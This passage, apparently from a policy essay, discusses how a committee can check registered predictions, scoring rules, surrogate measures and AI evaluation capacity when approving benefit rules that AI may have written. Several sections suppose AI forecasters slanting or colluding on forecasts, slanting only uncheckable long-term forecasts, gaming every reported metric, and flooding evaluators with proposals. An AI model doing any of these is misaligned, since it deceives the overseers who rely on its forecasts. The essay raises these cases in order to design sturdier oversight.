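The choice of measure probably matters most, because even useless rules would often look good on one of several measures if the ministry could pick afterwards. If the ministry picks beforehand, it will prefer outcomes it expects to go well, such as waiting time, so the committee should name the outcomes, as it should in a trial. The committee can also replace some claims that something won't happen with claims that people can check. For example, anyone can look up whether wrong refusals rose by more than 3 points in any of eight listed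 groups, whereas nobody can verify the broader claim that no group of claimants will be worse off. This check would still miss harm to a group that isn't on the list.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers once had much the same freedom to choose their measure of success after a trial. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

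None of the earlier trials were registered in advance, while all 25 later trials declared their main outcome in a public register before publishing. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose, they might have presented that benefit as the main result, and the success rate would then have looked much as it did before 2000.

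All the later trials in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. For example, the later trials compared treatments with placebos about as often as the earlier ones. The earlier trials more often measured outcomes like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. But among only the trials that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. It is harder to rule out that researchers had already found the best treatments and that new ones had less to add.

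A register is also of little use unless someone compares it with the final report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. In 58 of them, the published outcomes did not match the ones declared beforehand. The trial researchers had left out many declared outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of these 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials had broken.

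Each comparison took one to seven hours. That is encouraging for the committee, because it can check a report against a list without understanding heart disease or weighted criteria. Unlike the letter writers, the committee can also refuse to renew the rules until the ministry corrects its report.

Psychologists have gone further with *registered reports*. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers collect any data. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

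Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. Parapsychology offers a cleaner comparison. If telepathy does not exist, every significant result is a false positive, and chance alone would make about 5 per cent of tests significant. *Registered reports*, a study of an early version of the format, found that 8.4 per cent of tests were significant in parapsychology's registered reports and 28.4 per cent in its other papers.

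Weaker forms of registration have a poorer record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies and found no lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found the same for randomized trials in economics, where many registrations were too vague to constrain anybody. Trials that also registered a detailed analysis plan showed fewer signs of selective reporting. The committee should therefore expect little from a prediction that "decisions will become more accurate", even if the ministry registers it years ahead.

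### Scoring a forecast

The ministry's prediction either meets its threshold or misses it, so the ministry never has to reveal how confident it is. A committee that wants to know can ask for a probability and apply a scoring rule, a formula for grading a forecast against the outcome. The best-known is the Brier score, a penalty of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

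Suppose the ministry privately thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. If it says 0.6, its penalty will be 0.16 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, or 0.24 on average. If it says 0.9, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the average is 0.33. In general, a forecaster who believes p and says f expects a penalty of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of f affects only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. So the forecaster does best by reporting its real belief. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*.

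Chen and Yu (2021) point out in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* that a proper scoring rule can reward honesty without rewarding the work needed to forecast well. A ministry that honestly forecasts 50 per cent expects a penalty of 0.25. If a study would move its belief to either 80 or 20 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.16. If each point of penalty costs the ministry £1 million, the study saves it an expected £90,000, so it will not pay £200,000 for the study.

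### The option not taken

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty when the forecast doesn't affect what happens, as with the weather. But the committee wants to use forecasts to choose between options, and it will see how only one of them turns out. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains the difficulty with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that is easy to adapt to the benefit rules.

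An adviser who cares only about its score estimates the chance that each option will reduce wrong refusals. The true chances are 50 per cent for the new rules and 25 per cent for the old ones. If the adviser reports both honestly, the committee adopts the new rules and the adviser's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it instead gives the new rules a 20 per cent chance and the old ones an honest 25 per cent, the committee keeps the old rules and the expected penalty drops to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The adviser improves its score by steering the committee to the worse but more predictable option. The committee never tries the new rules, so it doesn't discover that the forecast was false.

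The committee could remove the incentive by choosing at random, with a 95 per cent chance of taking its preferred option and a 5 per cent chance of taking the other. It would then divide each penalty by the probability of the option it took. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses this formula in its simulations. Penalties on the unlikely option are therefore multiplied by 20, and those on the preferred option by about 1.05. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1 and 0.95 × 1.05 ≈ 1, each forecast carries the same weight on average, whichever option the committee prefers.

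| Adviser's forecast for the new rules | Committee prefers | Expected penalty if the committee always follows its preference | Expected penalty with random choice and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | New rules | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 |
| 20% (slanted) | Old rules | 0.19 | 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 |

The adviser now scores worse with a slanted forecast than with an honest one. In the simulations, software agents quickly learned to report accurately under this scoring. When the decision maker always took the option that looked best, the agents learned to manipulate the decision, although Wang and Pfeiffer note that the decisions often turned out surprisingly well.

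Few institutions would accept this remedy. One time in 20, the result of a lottery would oblige the committee to impose on a million claimants a system it considered worse. If it thought the new rules only 20 per cent likely to be good, adopting them would be worth −68, so a 5 per cent chance of adopting them would mean an expected loss of 3.4. Members might accept that loss in theory, but when the lottery picked the bad option, everybody would want to draw again. An adviser who expected a second draw would go back to slanting its forecasts. The weights are also a problem, because an adviser who normally risks £1 million would occasionally risk £20 million.

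A lottery among claims is much easier to defend than one for the whole country. If caseworkers keep deciding a random 5 per cent of claims as a fallback, the committee can compare how both sets of rules perform every year and test both forecasts on thousands of cases. It would not learn about effects that depend on the whole country using one system, such as how lawyers respond.

### Rival forecasters and forecasters with a stake

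Hudson proposes replacing the lottery with two competing forecasters. Each forecaster's score is the other's penalty minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the committee towards a predictable option, because its rival's penalty falls as well.

Suppose both forecasters put the new rules at 20 per cent, and the committee judges each option by the more favourable forecast. It keeps the old rules, and both forecasters score zero. If one switched to the honest forecast of 50 per cent, the committee would adopt the new rules, and that forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.25 against its rival's 0.34, a gain of 0.09. The forecaster still reporting 20 per cent would expect to lose the same amount, so both report honestly about the best option. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this without favouring particular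 outcomes.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The experiments covered only a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training on the zero-sum score made models more accurate and removed manipulation they had already learned. A bigger worry for the committee is the scheme's assumption that forecasters try only to maximise their scores. If two AI systems both aim to get the new rules adopted, each can forecast 90 per cent. Their penalties will be identical and cancel out, so the exaggeration lowers neither score.

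*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with forecasters who gain from the decision. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it.

Say the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 50 per cent, and pays the forecaster £100 minus £100 times the Brier penalty. The forecaster thinks the chance is 30 per cent. An honest forecast earns £79 on average, while a forecast of 50 per cent earns £75 plus a £20 kickback. The mayor can remove the incentive to lie by paying £20 less whenever she rents the hall, which reduces the dishonest forecast's total to £75. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that keeps the expert honest must, in effect, cancel the expert's private gain in this way and leave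 an ordinary proper score.

The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If it is really £24, the forecaster keeps £4 after the deduction, enough to cover the expected loss from exaggerating by √(4/100), or 20 percentage points. Quadrupling the money that depends on accuracy would halve the exaggeration to 10 points. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind, so a rough estimate of the expert's interests still helps if enough money depends on accuracy.

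The benefit committee is in a worse position than the mayor because it never learns how the rules it refused would have worked, whereas she finds out whether it rained no matter where she held the ceremony. The committee also has to estimate how much the ministry would gain from adoption, or what an AI system wants, which it may be unable to find out. It would usually do better to hold the proposer to its registered prediction and get the probabilities from somebody else.

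### AI forecasters in 2026

By late 2026 the forecaster could be an AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

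AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so that comparison depends on statistical extrapolation.

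The committee could therefore get good independent forecasts of next year's waiting times at little cost. It should be wary of a record the proposer has compiled of its own forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so only comparisons between forecasters on the same questions mean much.

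A good record on short-term questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on fifteen-year ones. Wilson's questions covered a few months, and even the best forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did only as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that something, such as a new kind of illness or a change in how people work, upsets the patterns a forecaster relies on. Those patterns then have a 97 per cent chance of lasting three months, but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting fifteen years. A forecaster could be excellent on three-month questions without showing that it can foresee such a change.

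A self-interested system could also give honest short-term forecasts, which people can soon check, and slant only its long-term ones. Nobody can score a fifteen-year forecast made in 2026 until 2041, and by then the committee will have made its decision many times.

### Early measures in place of late ones

The committee can ask for a surrogate measure, which is an early, easily measured outcome used in place of the later one that matters. For example, the number of experienced caseworkers who remain after two years might be a surrogate for the loss of caseworkers' skill over fifteen.

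Heart doctors learned in the 1980s that a sensible surrogate can fail badly. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. Doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress extra heartbeats, in the reasonable belief that suppressing them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to confirm that belief.

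The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Kaplan and Irvin list CAST as the only one of the 30 earlier trials they reviewed in which the treatment did significant harm.

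Extra heartbeats do predict death, but the drugs apparently also caused dangerous rhythms of their own, which did more harm than suppressing the extra beats did good. A surrogate can stand in fully for the final outcome only if the treatment affects that outcome entirely through the surrogate. The benefit rules could fail in a similar way. Offices with few appeals may generally make better decisions, but new rules could cut appeals by producing refusal letters that applicants don't understand.

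Newer methods combine several surrogates, because one may pick up an effect the others miss. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index*. An analyst uses old records containing both early and late outcomes to estimate a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones combined. The analyst then applies the formula to the early results of a new trial and compares the groups' predicted late outcomes.

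Suppose that, in old records, claimants who were behind on rent after six months went on to spend three more days in hospital than otherwise similar people, and those who had lost touch with their doctor spent five more. If the new rules raise the share behind on rent by 2 percentage points and lower the share out of touch with their doctor by 1 point, the index predicts 0.02 × 3 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.01 extra hospital days per claimant. That is 10,000 extra days among a million claimants, a net effect that neither measure would have shown alone.

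Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California. Its estimate, based on employment figures from the first year and a half, closely matched the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

The index still assumes that the early measures capture every route from the new rules to the later outcome, and that the past relationship between those measures and the outcome still holds. Using several surrogates makes the first assumption more plausible, but a harm like the one in CAST could still arise by a route that none of them captures. The second assumption is doubtful for anything without a precedent. For example, no records show what happens to a country fifteen years after it stops training people to judge disability claims.

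### Payment by results

A prediction has little force if nothing happens when it fails. The most direct consequence is financial, and governments have tried paying for results in job training, family support and prisons. This has had mixed success, largely because providers can often raise their measured results by choosing whom to help.

Suppose a government pays £4,000 for each enrolled person who finds work, and helping one person costs £1,200. Among people who are easy to place, 60 per cent would find work without help and 65 per cent with it. Among those who are hard to place, the figures are 10 and 25 per cent.

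| Per person enrolled | Profit with help | Profit without help | Extra jobs per 100 people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to place | £1,400 | £2,400 | 5 |
| Hard to place | −£200 | £400 | 15 |

The provider earns most by enrolling people who are easy to place and doing nothing for them. It loses money by helping people who are hard to place, even though help would do them the most good.

Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, tried to prevent this by paying contractors more for people who were harder to place, including many on disability benefits, but the extra payment was too small. In 2014 the National Audit Office reported that contractors planned to spend 54 per cent less on each person in the harder groups than they had said in their bids.

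Another British scheme counted success without a comparison group. The Troubled Families programme paid councils up to £4,000 for each family whose problems eased, for example when the children went back to school or a parent found work. In 2015 the government announced that councils had turned around 99 per cent of about 118,000 families. A year later the official evaluation found no significant effect on the main outcomes. Families tend to enter such a programme when their problems are at their worst, and many would have improved without it.

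From 2010, investors paid for support for men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than a year. The government agreed to repay them if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5 per cent compared with similar men released elsewhere. The measure counted every eligible man, whether or not he accepted help, so the organisers gained nothing by choosing the men least likely to reoffend. Reconvictions fell by 9 per cent, and the government repaid the investors in 2017. The two groups were matched rather than randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

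The same design would change the incentives in the job-training example. If the government paid £10,000 for each job beyond what a comparison group achieved, the provider would gain £300 on average by helping a hard-to-place person and lose £700 by helping an easy-to-place one. For the benefit rules, the consequence should likewise depend on all claims the lottery assigned to the new rules, including any the system passed back to a caseworker as too difficult.

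### Agreed updates to medical devices

The reward can be permission instead of money. In December 2022, the US Congress let medical device makers get approval for future changes along with the device. This suits AI software because makers may want to retrain it every few months, and a new application for each version could take longer than that.

In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks makers to describe the changes they intend to make, assess the benefits and risks, and set out how they will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, including the pass criteria. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours on scans might commit to releasing a new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one and raises no more false alarms. Under the plan, the maker can release a version without asking the FDA again only if it meets these criteria.

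This is close to a registered prediction with an automatic consequence, and the regulator has to judge the test only once. But the maker usually runs the test, and a failure rules out only that version, so the maker can keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. A committee that gave the benefit system similar permission should also count failed attempts and require new claims for each test.

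### When a rewarded measure loses its meaning

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. A measure is informative because good work usually produces a good score. Once a good score is rewarded, people look for other ways to get one.

Suppose 40 of 100 benefit offices make good decisions, and that 80 per cent of good offices and 20 per cent of bad ones have few decisions reversed on appeal. That makes 32 good offices and 12 bad ones, so an office with few reversals is 73 per cent likely to be good. The ministry then starts paying a bonus to offices with few reversals. Half of the offices that had too many to qualify learn to write up their decisions so that tribunals seldom reverse them, without deciding claims any better. Now 36 good offices and 36 bad ones qualify, so a qualifying office is only 50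 per cent likely to be good, compared with 40 per cent for an office picked at random.

An American job-training programme of the 1980s and 1990s rewarded local centres according to whether trainees had jobs, and at what wages, soon after leaving. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith compared those figures with the results of a randomized experiment. They found that the figures had little relation to how much the training helped people in the long run, and that for some groups the relation was negative.

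Registered predictions make gaming easier in one respect, because the proposer knows years ahead which number will count. The committee could reduce this advantage, without letting anyone redefine success, by registering twelve measures with a threshold for each and drawing lots at the end to decide which three will count. The ministry would then have to do well on all twelve, which is harder to fake than doing well on one. An AI system that writes every file might still be able to fake all twelve.

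The committee can also track a measure that proposers are not rewarded for improving, such as claimants' health a year later. If reversals fall and health does not improve, the offices have probably learned to write better files. But once the committee starts refusing renewals because of the health figures, proposers will have a reason to target those figures too.

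## What checking costs in time and competitive position

A year spent testing the benefit rules is another year in which claimants wait five months for a decision. If the rules are good, those claimants lose what the rules would have given them. The committee also has to pay for the test, and good rules will sometimes fail it by chance. Few people can run such tests well, so testing one plan often delays another. Anyone who waits for a test can also fall behind a rival who doesn't.

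### When a test is worth the delay

Suppose the committee would accept the rules if it could not test them. A test then helps only by stopping bad rules, and it is worth running if

(1 − p)·L·s > p·g·t + p·f·G + c

The left-hand side is the average loss the test prevents. It is the probability that the rules are bad, times the loss from adopting bad rules, times the chance s that the test catches them. On the right-hand side, g is what good rules are worth each month, t is the delay in months, f is the chance that the test wrongly fails good rules, and c is the expense.

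Suppose the committee is 70 per cent sure of the rules, and the test catches bad rules 80 per cent of the time. With L = 100, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 100 × 0.8 = 24. Good rules are worth 1 a month for five years, so g = 1 and G = 60. If f is 0.1 and c is 2, the right-hand side is 0.7t + 6.2, and testing is worthwhile if it takes no more than about 25 months. If the loss from bad rules were only 20, the left-hand side would fall to 4.8, and even an instant test would not be worthwhile. The committee should then adopt the rules and monitor the results, keeping caseworkers as a fallback.

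The formula counts the benefits missed during the waiting months as permanently lost. This is correct if the rules would end on a fixed date. If they would run for five years whenever they started, a delay only postpones the benefits. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a year's delay then reduces the value of good rules by about 3, not the 12 given by the formula.

A committee that would otherwise refuse the rules has less to lose by waiting, because a delay only reduces a benefit that a refusal would have lost entirely. If the committee thinks the rules are 50 per cent likely to be good, the same test is worth running if it takes no more than about 33 months.

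### Ground lost to rivals

Suppose each month of waiting also gives a rival an advantage worth r if the rules are good. The loss from delay then rises from p·g·t to p·(g + r)·t. The table shows the longest test worth running, with everything else unchanged.

| Monthly loss to rivals (r) | Bad rules cost 50 | Bad rules cost 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 13 months |
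| 3 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 9 | under 1 month | 2.5 months |

With competition, a test must be shorter to be worthwhile. But a quick test can be worth running even when the committee loses nine times as much to rivals as it does in benefits for each month of delay.

Some competitive losses come all at once. Suppose a rival will be ready in six months, and finishing second would cost 20 if the rules are good. A test that takes less than six months avoids this loss. A longer one adds 0.7 × 20 = 14 to the cost, bringing the total to at least 24.4, just above the test's value of 24. The longest worthwhile test is therefore six months instead of 25.

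A rival that acts while an organization is still checking a plan does not always benefit from its head start. If the plan is bad, the rival finds out first and suffers the consequences. A benefits ministry also has few rivals. Falling behind is a much more serious problem for a company that sells AI systems, or for a government that thinks its security depends on having the best ones.

### Results that go out of date

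AI developers have another reason to resist slow tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow roughly tenfold during a year-long trial. At the pace METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling, they would grow a little more than threefold.

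The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether they were.

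A trial of AI help in biology shows how quickly a result can become outdated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group.

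The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out before it ended. The results were published on 18 February 2026. At METR's latest pace, models' time horizons on software tasks would have more than quadrupled between the start of the trial and publication. Their ability to help novices in a laboratory may improve more slowly, but nobody deciding in February what to do about the newest models could assume that it had not improved.

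The trial left much uncertain, even about the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of people without AI to finish, but only 6.6 per cent did. With so few successes, they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooled results from all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate and conclude that biosecurity policy needs continuous testing instead of one verdict on current models.

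Some of the findings should last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. A later model with more biology knowledge would not necessarily make it easier to learn this from written instructions.

A trial of something fixed, such as the text of the benefit rules, remains valid as AI improves. But by the time those rules pass the trial, the system that wrote them can probably produce better ones that nobody has tested. The committee can adopt the tested version and start testing the next. If each yearly version is worth 0.2 a month more than the last, the committee gives up 2.4 a year by staying one version behind, while the tested rules bring in 12.

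Checking a plan is harder when it includes the AI system itself and the developer replaces the model every few months. The committee then has to assume that the new model handles claims as the old one did. The committee could accept only the version it tested, or require each new version to repeat a short standard test before deciding any claims.

### Checks that were fast

Tests are often slow for reasons that have little to do with the evidence they need. In March 2020 British researchers started RECOVERY, a randomized trial of treatments for patients hospitalized with Covid. They began recruiting nine days after submitting their protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that they had randomized 11,303 patients in 176 hospitals by 8 June and announced the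 results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, on 16 June. The trial took 98 days to establish that the drug cut deaths among ventilated patients by a third, according to *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials*.

*Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that the researchers streamlined everything, following a 1980s heart-attack trial that had kept the work of enrolling each patient to a minimum. This let busy hospitals take part without much research staff. The researchers also tested several treatments at once and dropped those that didn't work, such as hydroxychloroquine.

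The committee could copy much of this. Its trial of the benefit rules needs about 6,600 claims, which the country receives in two or three days, so a trial spread over every office would get enough cases quickly. But better organisation cannot shorten the time needed to observe outcomes. RECOVERY had to follow patients for 28 days because its main outcome was death within that period, and some harms from the benefit rules would take a year or more to appear.

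Covid vaccine developers saved time mainly by spending money earlier. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January 2020, and at least ten vaccines had some form of authorization by the end of the year, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*. Developing a vaccine normally takes a decade or more. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* describes how developers, with large public investments, started big trials and built factories before they could be confident the vaccines would work. The applications for approval still contained more efficacy data than is usual for a vaccine.

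Someone has to pay for the failures. *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development in the UK* gives an estimate of $31 million to $68 million for taking one vaccine through the early trials. It also notes that overlapping the phases can increase investors' risk enough to require charitable funding.

The ministry could train staff and build the computer system during the trial, and abandon both efforts if the rules fail. In the break-even formula, this would raise c but lower t. With the committee's figures, each month saved is worth 0.7, or 2.8 if rivals also gain 3 a month.

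Companies routinely test ideas when the results appear immediately. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported in 2017 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other companies each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, an employee suggested a new way to display advertising headlines, but managers gave the idea a low priority and left it for more than six months, far longer than it eventually took to test. When an engineer tried it on some users, revenue rose so fast that it set off an alarm within hours. The change increased revenue by 12 per cent.

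### Evidence from medicines, finance and AI

Research on medicines gives the best evidence of the harm done by slow approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs had saved patients at least 140,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most. Most of the gain came without lowering the formal standard of evidence, because the delay had largely come from a shortage of reviewers.

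Demanding regulation did not make American patients wait longest for new medicines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that, of the 190 new medicines that both America and Europe had approved, America approved 121 first.

The length of the trials may be more damaging. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies invest less in treatments for cancers that patients survive for longer. Showing that a drug extends life takes longer for those cancers, which leaves less time on the patent. Requiring long tests can therefore discourage proposers from developing some good plans, and the break-even formula leaves out this loss because it covers only plans that somebody has already submitted.

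Some financial regulators let companies start selling while the check is under way. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company offers a new product to a limited number of customers under the regulator's supervision. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues studied the first one, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. After entering, companies raised about 15 per cent more capital than companies that had not entered, and their chance of raising any rose by half.

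Being checked apparently helped these companies compete, perhaps because it reassured investors. But the regulator had chosen them from a larger group of applicants, and some might have attracted money anyway. Investors' enthusiasm is also poor evidence that customers were better off.

Much less evidence supports the claim that American restrictions on AI models in 2026 helped Chinese developers. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* repeats a CNBC report that strict controls could have this effect. Its example is GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that businesses can download free, adapt and run on their own servers. Those features would have given businesses reasons to choose it even without American restrictions, and the article gives no figures for customers who switched.

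The delays were also short. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13. If a rival is six months behind, 19 days is about a tenth of the lead. The suddenness of the Fable 5 withdrawal may have done more harm than its length. Customers lost the model overnight with no date for its return, which gave businesses abroad a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off. A check with a published timetable would not have that effect.

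### Too few evaluators

The roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's AI evaluations should take about a day, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up the model, restart failed runs and check whether it cheated. METR doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every release, and it publishes some results long after a model comes out.

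Better models also make the tests more expensive. METR judges how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, but in January it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million.

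Governments have not kept up with AI development. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities. Taylor set up CAISI, the American government's testing centre, and now runs an AI company. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* adds that the centre struggles to recruit people who could earn much more in private companies.

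AI systems can do some of the evaluators' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March. But the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, CAISI's whole appropriation would cover AI use for about 17 people, excluding their salaries.

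A small shortage of evaluators can cause very long delays. Suppose a team can finish 50 tests a year on average, with proposals arriving at random and tests varying in length. Queueing theory gives the average time from submission to result as 1/(50 − a) years, where a is the number of proposals that arrive in a year. With 40 proposals, the average is about five weeks. With 49, it is a year. Raising the team's capacity from 50 tests to 55 would cut that year to two months. An AI system could submit more than 50 proposals in an afternoon, and if more than 50 arrive each year, the queue grows without limit.

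In the break-even formula, c should therefore include the value of what the evaluators would otherwise have achieved. If testing the benefit rules displaces another test worth 10, c rises from 2 to 12, and the longest test worth running drops from 25 months to 11.

Timing also matters when testing capacity is scarce. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems* (Tian, 2026) includes a model of a manager whose experiments use up limited capacity. Under the model's assumptions, it can be best to save capacity at first and then test as much as possible as the final decision approaches. Testing AI late has the further advantage that the results apply to the version people will use. But by then the developer has usually planned the launch, and everybody involved wants the results to support it.

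### How a veto becomes a formality

Rivalry can make a veto worthless even if the committee keeps it. Suppose the committee would lose K by refusing the benefit rules, because a rival would move ahead. Like the loss from abandoning a rollout midway, this lowers the acceptance threshold, from 0.625 to 0.25 if K is 60. If K is more than 100, the committee should accept anything.

The test loses its value before that point. In the earlier example, a rule that fails the test is still 23 per cent likely to be good. If K is more than about 64, the committee will accept the rule anyway, so the test takes time and money without affecting the decision.

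A proposer who knows that a committee may check less when it fears falling behind will often mention competitors. The committee should treat "our competitors will do this by June" as a claim like any other and ask the proposer to register it. If June passes and no competitor has done it, the committee should give less weight to the next such warning.

Deadlines put similar pressure on reviewers. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that FDA approvals had bunched just before the agency's new deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of the analysis. If the finding is right, hiring reviewers was a safer way to save time than setting deadlines.

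CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how testing can continue without affecting decisions. The centre seems to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the government forced it off the market, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on what happened. CAISI did not have a veto, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government have any legal duty to heed its findings.

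Officials had also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House advisers including David Sacks warned at the time that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Sacks may have been right about the delay, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision followed the evidence.

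### Reducing the pressure

A committee that tests everything will be under constant pressure to hurry. It can relieve some of that pressure by matching the test to the stakes. Under the break-even formula, it should skip the test when a bad plan would mean a loss of 20, and test for up to two years when the loss would be 100. The committee has to classify the stakes itself, because proposers will understate the possible loss or divide a large plan into small ones.

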